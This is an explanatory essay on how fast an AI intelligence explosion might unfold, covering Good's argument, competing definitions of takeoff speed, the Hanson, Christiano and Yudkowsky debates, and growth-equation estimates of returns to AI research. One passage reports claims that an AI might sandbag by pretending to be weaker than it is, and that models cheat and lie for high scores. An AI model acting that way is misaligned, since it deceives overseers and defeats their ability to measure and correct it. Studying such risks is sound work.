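# How fast an intelligence explosion would unfold, and which institutions would shape it

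## The idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI and progress speeds up as a result. The phrase comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to a series of ever better designs. For decades this was speculation about machines nobody could build. It became a practical question when companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI began handing large parts of their own research to the AI systems they sell. People now disagree about how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen, and who would control it or gain from it.

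### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences to make the case. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
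4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. (Later models dispute this step.)
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not explain why the machine should be able to improve on itself. Presumably he reasoned that people, who are worse designers, had managed to build it. That reasoning is hard to fault as long as a better design exists. But an explosion also depends on how much better each machine is than the one before and how long each takes to build, and neither follows from his definition of the machine.

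In three hypothetical cases, every machine designs a better one, but progress speeds up only in the third, where design time shrinks. First, suppose each machine takes a year to design a successor twice as good. Ability then doubles every year, which is fast but steady. Second, suppose the first successor is 50 per cent better, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent and so on. The machines keep improving for ever but never exceed about 2.4 times the ability of the original. Third, suppose every successor is twice as good and takes half as long to design as the last: a year, then six months, then three. Ability then grows without limit within two years.

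Economists have made the same objection formally. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that the explosion may not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may stall without some input that AI cannot supply. They also define an intelligence explosion more strictly than most people do, as AI ability going to infinity in finite time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the term more loosely for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They regard infinite growth as an artefact of the equations, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

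Good was less certain than his "unquestionably" suggests. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a much weaker claim than infinite growth. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and wondered in a note whether a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as companies and countries can. He still thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

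Good had little evidence for that. In the 1965 paper he called it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Much depends on this guess about the cost of extra intelligence, and he had no measurements to support it. He also pushed back his dates, from 1978 in the 1962 essay to more likely than not before the end of the century in the later paper. The missed dates don't undermine his logic, but they suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, and he may have been too optimistic about the next one as well.

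### What goes into better AI

The leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Developers train a network by running many chips for weeks or months to adjust those values until it predicts text and solves problems well. During inference, when the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks, the values stay fixed. Training is a large one-time cost for each model, while the cost of inference grows with use. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow.

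Better models come from compute, algorithms, data and people. Compute is the computation available for training AI, running it and testing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into ability, and algorithmic efficiency means how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Chan and colleagues warn that, because compute and algorithms have grown together, some gains attributed to algorithms in this period may have depended on having more chips.

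Training data used to consist of text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. More recently, in mathematics and coding, models have generated their own attempts at problems and learned from whether they succeeded. This works best where a computer can check success quickly, which is one reason AI has advanced so unevenly. The people are the researchers and engineers who decide what to try, write the code and read the results. Their experiments use compute as well as time. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

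Automated researchers could matter so much because once a company has trained a model that can do a researcher's job, it can run a great many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many using tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On AI research tasks, a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens over what would be an eight-hour day for a person. That gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, now employ thousands of researchers.

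That calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than present ones, and that all those chips would go to research, though paying customers need many of them. Twenty million such systems would also have to share chips with experiments, so their output would not grow in proportion to their numbers.

### What it means to automate AI research

AI research involves several quite different jobs. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who make small trial models work at full scale, staff who look for new training data and safety teams who check the results. Some of these jobs are much easier to hand over to AI than others. An AI system can already write and debug most code, but it may be some time before one can negotiate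 the purchase of an undigitised collection of scientific papers.

A small example of the easy part comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team who now works at Anthropic. He trained a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2 in three hours on eight chips, where the original had needed 168 hours on 32. After months more work, he cut this to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent, a system that works through a task by itself, and within a week it had cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes. The agent's improvements were ordinary, such as better starting values for the training run, but Karpathy had missed them.

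Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured as the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

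The most capable models in late 2026 come from a handful of firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues quote similar but vaguer statements from OpenAI and Google. Writing code is only part of research, though. By Anthropic's count, AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

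Recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems doing part or all of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, while on the loosest definitions, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, almost any technology qualifies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, treats Good's explosion as a process of reinvestment, in which intelligence yields returns when it is used to produce more intelligence. Small literal examples already exist. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a better way to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1 per cent.

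Automation and acceleration are separate. Machines could do all the research and progress could still slow down, if ideas became harder to find faster than the machines improved. Progress could also speed up while people remained in charge, as Anthropic argues. One objection is that choosing which problems to work on, which people still do, matters most. Anthropic replies that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible as a description of recent years, but Anthropic has an obvious stake in the answer, and its reply leaves open whether fixes alone can sustain progress once the gains from the last big idea run out.

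### Ability, output and power

People who speak of an intelligence explosion may mean that AI ability rises rapidly, that economic output does, or that one company or state gains overwhelming power over everyone else. These are easy to confuse, but a surge in ability would not guarantee a surge in output, which in turn would not guarantee that anyone gained such power.

The loop that improves AI needs only skill at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability, and they show that it can accelerate by itself while broad capability, which raises output across the economy, does not. Mathematics, software and other work that a computer can check would pull ahead, while messier fields would lag. There is already some gap between what AI can do and its effect on output. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors, nine in ten reported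 that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Chan and colleagues think that even AI far beyond people in every field might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval still took their usual time.

Output can also surge without anyone coming to dominate. If several companies and countries have systems of similar quality, the gains spread and rivals continue to limit one another's power. Large economic change does not require an explosion in ability. Anthropic thinks models are unlikely to stop improving, but it expects that even if they did, a company of 100 people would do more and more of the work of 1,000 as existing tools spread.

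Chan and colleagues suggest that a state with a modest lead in military research or operations might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, for instance in cyberspace. This would not require economic growth to rise first, so anyone who waits for a jump in growth as the warning sign could miss the change that matters most to governments.

### A burst of months or a change over decades

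Two pictures of how an intelligence explosion would unfold have long competed. In one, it takes months and happens largely inside a single company. The company's AI finds better algorithms, the company uses the improved AI for further research, and the cycle repeats on the chips it already owns. This software loop could run quickly because nobody has to build a factory between rounds. In the extreme version, which The Decoder reports from Anthropic's own scenarios, only compute limits the pace. Outsiders might learn of the explosion late, since companies use new systems internally before releasing them.

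In the other picture, the feedback runs through the whole economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips, power stations and data that make the next AI better. Each round has to wait for construction, customers and loans, and firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, so the transformation takes decades.

The two are partly compatible, since AI ability could rise sharply within months and the economy could still need decades to absorb it. The disagreement is over whether ability can advance that quickly on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

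Institutions can alter either course. Good wanted there to be eventually a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. In the United States, local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, which affects any path that depends on more chips. A burst inside one company would depend more on that company's own decisions, starting with how it divides its chips between customers and research. OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), described recursive self-improvement in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, and Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

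Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period, with tools to verify compliance. They add that a badly drafted limit could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

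## What counts as a fast or slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period between AI that matches people at some stated range of work and AI that far surpasses them, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. Forecasters have measured it in at least four ways, with different start and end points, and one of the four tracks the world economy rather than AI systems. So two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow may expect the same future.

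Takeoff speed differs from timelines, the field's word for how long AI will take to reach some milestone. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts of November 2026, lists milestones including AI that has taken over AI research, AI that is visibly in charge of the world, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task) in 2050 has short timelines but expects a slow takeoff. Someone who expects both in 2050 has long timelines but expects a fast takeoff.

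The timing and speed of takeoff may still be linked. In the simulations behind the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the small research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, early takeoffs tend to be fast. This is partly because whatever makes AI very useful to researchers before it replaces them also makes it very useful for research afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, is not sure about this link. If takeoff comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to cross the threshold may use it wastefully, which would leave a lot of room for quick gains.

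### Four ways to time it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Between human level and superintelligence he placed a "crossover", the point at which the AI itself supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it. It's hard to say when AI reaches human level, because AI systems have long been far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

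Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later ran safety work at the US government's AI agency, defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* he predicted that world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. That would be a slow takeoff. In a fast one, output would double within a year without a complete four-year doubling first. Even a slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than today's, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post summarising Christiano's later argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

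Christiano drew on economic history for this. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, before growth slowed after 1975. No doubling in the list took less than a third as long as the one before it. A jump from doublings of well over four years to doublings of one year would therefore break a very old pattern. Kokotajlo looked for earlier breaks of that size. The start of farming, around 9000 BC, may have been one, though the records are sparse. The growth in the three centuries after 1300 is a doubtful case, because part of it was recovery from a fall in output over the previous two centuries.

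Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023, written while he was at the foundation Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. "Can do" means that the AI is clever enough in principle, though a company might still have to adapt it to the task or connect it to a robot, as Astral Codex Ten explains in a second post, on Davidson's model.

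To turn those two points into a number of years, Davidson estimated the distance between them in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. People of modest ability can do perhaps a fifth of jobs, and their brains differ from those of the most intelligent people by less than a factor of ten, which suggests a short distance. But OpenAI's GPT-4 needed about 100 times the effective compute of GPT-3, and that improvement looked smaller than going from 20 per cent of jobs to all of them, which suggests a longer one. Davidson settled on a range from ten times to a billion times, with the most likely values around 10,000. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year at first and much faster once AI did a good deal of the research. From these inputs, each an educated guess at best, he estimated that the passage would take about three years, with superintelligence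 1 to 12 months later.

The AI Futures Project measures the time between named milestones. The two most important skills on its list are coding and what it calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results.

| Milestone | Rough meaning | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces all of a company's coders | With no human coders and 5% of the company's compute, work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
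| Superhuman AI researcher | Replaces all of its researchers too | With 1% of the compute, research taste equals that of a staff who are all as good as the best human researcher; must also be an automated coder |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than any researcher | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
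| Artificial superintelligence | Far better than any expert | The same, but with a lead over the best person twice the best person's lead over the median professional |

The group measures a researcher's lead in standard deviations. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be nine above it. Nobody could check that directly, since no human population contains such a person. The superhuman AI researcher is an easier milestone to picture. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best researchers in the world but no AI.

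The labels have changed meaning, which makes older forecasts hard to compare with newer ones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) first defined a superhuman AI researcher as one that works 30 times faster than the best human and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The later definition only requires it to match the best people.

That first forecast also shows how an assumed AI speedup can turn years of work into months. For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need to cross it without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips, and then how much AI would speed them up. They estimated that getting from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years of human effort, with AI making software progress 25 times as fast at the start of the gap and 250 times as fast at the end. The middle of their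 forecast for crossing it was about four months. But the plausible range for the human effort alone ran from 2.3 to 380 years, so the four-month figure depends on a very uncertain guess.

By December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than three years. In its latest forecasts, the group predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

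### The same history on four clocks

Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in early 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI in early 2028, and superintelligence follows in 2029. AI can do 20 per cent of jobs in 2027 and all of them by 2030, with jobs that need skilled hands coming last. Firms and regulators move slowly, so world output takes four years to double, from the start of 2029 to the start of 2033. It then doubles again during 2034.

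| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI, early 2028 | Superintelligence, 2029 | One to two years: moderate |
| Davidson | 20% of jobs, 2027 | All jobs, 2030 | About three years |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling, 2029 to 2033 | One-year doubling, 2034 | Slow |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher, early 2027 | Top-expert-dominating AI, early 2028 | One year: fast |

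The one-year figure has no official label, but a year is very little time to get from automating AI research to automating nearly all office work. Davidson's three-year figure depends on what counts as a job. Elsewhere in his report he writes of AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and by that measure the takeoff in this history would end in early 2028, after about a year. Manual work accounts for the other two years.

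Christiano's measure differs from the others because slower adoption can turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. Suppose firms and regulators prevented any use of AI until 2034, and output then doubled in a single year. The takeoff would count as fast because no four-year doubling came first, even though the AI systems were the same.

Steady growth in AI can have the same effect, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, because the part of the economy that AI drives may be tiny until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI adds 0.2 units of output to an economy of 100, and the AI part grows tenfold every year while the rest stands still. AI's output goes from 0.2 units to 2, 20 and then 200. Total output grows by 2 per cent in the first year, 18 per cent in the second and 150 per cent in the third, which is a fast takeoff even though AI's growth rate never changed. If the AI part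 grew only 2.5-fold a year, total output would double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would be slow.

Economic output is a reasonable guide to whether the public will notice a takeoff in time, but it can be a very misleading measure of how quickly AI itself improves.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

A process is continuous if it passes through every intermediate level, without jumps. Davidson dislikes the phrase "slow takeoff" because many people treat "continuous" and "slow" as the same thing, though a continuous takeoff can be fast. His own model contains no jumps, yet in it AI goes from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them within four years.

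Progress can also be smooth on one scale and abrupt on the scale people care about. In one of Astral Codex Ten's illustrations, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

Although gradual takeoffs are called "slow", they also tend to arrive sooner than sudden ones. If early, mediocre AI already speeds up research a little, AI is further along at every date than in a world where little changes until somebody has the crucial insight. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may therefore have good reason to expect powerful AI earlier than someone who expects a sudden one.

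A true jump would need something else, such as a new kind of AI that works far better than today's neural networks and makes calculations about compute irrelevant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, has long thought this likely enough to plan for. Whether AI advances in jumps or gradually was central to both debates that shaped the field's vocabulary.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

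The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on a blog. Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people invented many things over decades or centuries and each invention made others possible. Gears led to the steam engine, for example, and the steam engine to the railway, so industrialisation has no exact date. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had AI something like a human mind, more compute and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence in between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started counting.

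Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploads, working copies of human brains in software. That prediction has held up poorly, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His general picture has held up better, because AI has improved through a long run of gains at several rival companies, with no single invention marking the start.

This does not refute Yudkowsky, because his prediction covers only the period after AI reaches roughly human level. The relevant evidence is what happens as AI takes over research, and so far it favours him on speed. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision rose steeply over a few months in 2026. Hanson's estimate of decades looks too long for AI research at anything like that pace, though it could still be right for the economy as a whole.

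### Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021

By 2021 Christiano had become the main defender of gradual takeoff, although he still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He argued that, in general, if people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and that version would have been useful too. Computers, ships and chess programs all improved this way. Somewhat less impressive AI should therefore be changing the economy before world-changing AI arrives.

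Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aircraft that could fly, not a bigger copy of one that had failed. He thought general intelligence was similar, and his favourite example was human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first changed little and the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. The intermediate species between chimpanzees and humans spanned about seven million years. If the 500 million years since complex animals appeared are scaled down to the length of AI's history since 1955, those seven million years become about one year.

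Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for him. He answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those abilities remained available until evolution reached them by chance. AI companies, he argued, are always looking for useful abilities and would pick up easy gains at once. Yudkowsky partly agreed but did not think it followed that a nearly general AI, with perhaps a tenth of the practical impact, would come before the fully general one.

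Events since 2021 have mostly fit Christiano's view on this point. Many useful but flawed systems came first, and their measured abilities rose along fairly regular curves. The best-known curve, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time. It seems to have steepened since 2024, which Kokotajlo attributed mainly to companies spending far more on one kind of training. But the curve may overstate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from late 2026, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. None of this rules out a future discovery of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

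Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that past growth curves reflect the amount of intelligence at work in the past, so they leave out the feedback from AI improving AI. If AI minds ran a million times as fast as human ones, they would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason why the power of computer chips should go on doubling every year and a half, as it did when people designed them. Christiano agreed that the feedback would lead to runaway growth, but argued that it would not start with a jump, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

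The mediocre stage seems to have arrived. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If the estimate is about right, the acceleration is gradual, as Christiano expected.

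Paul Christiano said AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated" in a podcast interview excerpted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In the interview itself, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Under his 2018 test, a takeoff counts as slow only if world output grows by something like 19 per cent a year for four years before it first doubles in a single year. If superintelligence came by the end of 2027, the takeoff could meet that test only if the world were slow to put it to use. Christiano could therefore be right that AI improves smoothly, and the takeoff could still count as fast by his own definition.

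Yudkowsky also gave two lesser arguments that output would give little warning. The first was that regulation delays even working products, and he seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. Most executives in the survey had seen no effect from AI, which fits this argument, though slow habits could explain it equally well. The second was that a superintelligent AI with plans of its own might pretend to be weaker than it was. The evidence for this is less direct, because it concerns AI that makes itself look better than it is. Christiano (2026), in the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

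The two camps now differ less than they did. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a later podcast by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation only around 2040, gave it about 20 per cent. They agreed that the gap between them was not huge.

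## Whether the software loop can sustain itself

The software loop gives a company more and more AI research from the chips it already has, but each improvement uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more work. The loop accelerates if the supply of research grows faster than the amount needed for the next step. Otherwise it levels off or stops. Economists had a model of this long before AI could do research, and nearly all recent estimates start from it.

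### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that reflects each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the fact that, in practice, some researchers try the same idea or wait for one another. Doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress if λ were 1, but with λ at 0.6 it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

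The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which shrinks as A rises. With β at 0.5 and a constant staff, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 30 per cent. Roughly the same thing happens in the rest of the economy, where Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe growth as a rising number of researchers multiplied by their falling productivity. Chip density kept doubling for decades, but each doubling eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

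Now suppose AI does all the research. The labour available is then the compute for running AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency, because twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting L = C × A into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With the stock of chips held fixed, only A can change. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, and if the two are equal, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so the loop accelerates when r is above 1.

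Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this without exponents by imagining AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes one AI two papers, and so two months. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two AIs three months to write six papers, and the third takes four AIs four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of AIs doubles each time.

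### Ten doublings

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. This factor is constant because raising efficiency from 1 to 2 changes the growth rate by the same proportion as raising it from 512 to 1,024.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
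| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% of the last | 7.5 months | 11.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | Same as the last | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% of the last | 13.9 months | 41.8 months |

Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient, and twenty about a million times. The accelerating loop completes ten doublings only about six months sooner than the fizzling one, and the two are hard to tell apart during the first few doublings. The accelerating loop completes twenty doublings more than two years sooner.

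With λ at 0.6, infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 months in total, so the equation gives infinite efficiency in a finite time. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from Oxford, that the equation could still describe a long stretch of real progress before something interrupts it.

A loop that fizzles out can also be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and no effort is duplicated. Efficiency improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they think is roughly today's pace when the gains from new chips are included. Progress would then slow, but by then the AI systems would be as good as human researchers.

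The value of r determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. For example, r is also 1.2 when λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, but ten doublings would then take 9.7 months, only slightly less than at a steady rate.

### Estimating r from past research

Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research. But r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and that definition applies to human researchers too. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

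Many of the figures in this debate go back to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to make such estimates by three researchers who worked at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it strengthens the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for Stockfish at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible but not the best guess.

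For other fields they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research effort by counting how many people had written relevant papers. Eth and Davidson used these figures and added a very rough one for algorithms of all kinds.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Records of individual tests |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 | Average progress, count of authors |
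| Computer vision | 1.4 | Average progress, count of authors |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Average progress, count of authors |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Average progress, count of authors |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | Median progress, growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees |

The two groups drew different conclusions from largely the same numbers. Epoch AI gave most weight to chess, where the data are best, and did not think the evidence for a self-sustaining software loop was strong. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to computer vision because it relies on neural networks, unlike the chess programs in the study. The plausible range of r for computer vision still runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raised their estimate to account for two kinds of progress that the figures leave out. Improvements made after the main training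 run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

Chess is a poor match for modern AI research, and the computer vision figure rests on effectively one data point. The estimates still suggest that software research has much higher returns than research in general, since Epoch AI puts r for the whole US economy at about 0.3. But we can't tell from them whether r for software is above 1.

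Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, later found higher central values, between 1.2 and 1.9, in three subfields of AI, although in two of the three the plausible range extended below 1. Chan and colleagues averaged those results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and with these values each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now.

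That λ is too high for the standard model, where it is at most 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if people working in parallel never duplicated anything and even helped one another. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, a common choice, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. Progress is still estimated to accelerate, but the five weeks would arrive much later.

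### How far and how fast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates the size of the whole explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company develops AI able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that this raises research labour 900-fold and that the stock of chips then stays fixed. Progress depends on experiments as well as labour, and in the central case each counts for half. The definition of r therefore changes slightly, to λ times labour's share divided by β.

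Three parameters drive the results:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because some of the extra labour duplicates other work and experiments are in short supply. In Forethought's simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. A small survey of AI researchers suggested a figure between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy gains.

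They reached their r of 1.2 through a chain of corrections:

1. They started from 1.4, the figure for computer vision.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce smarter AI as well as cheaper AI.
3. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after training.
4. They lowered it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
5. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers in the past could find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and on a fixed stock of chips they could not.
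6. They lowered it to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

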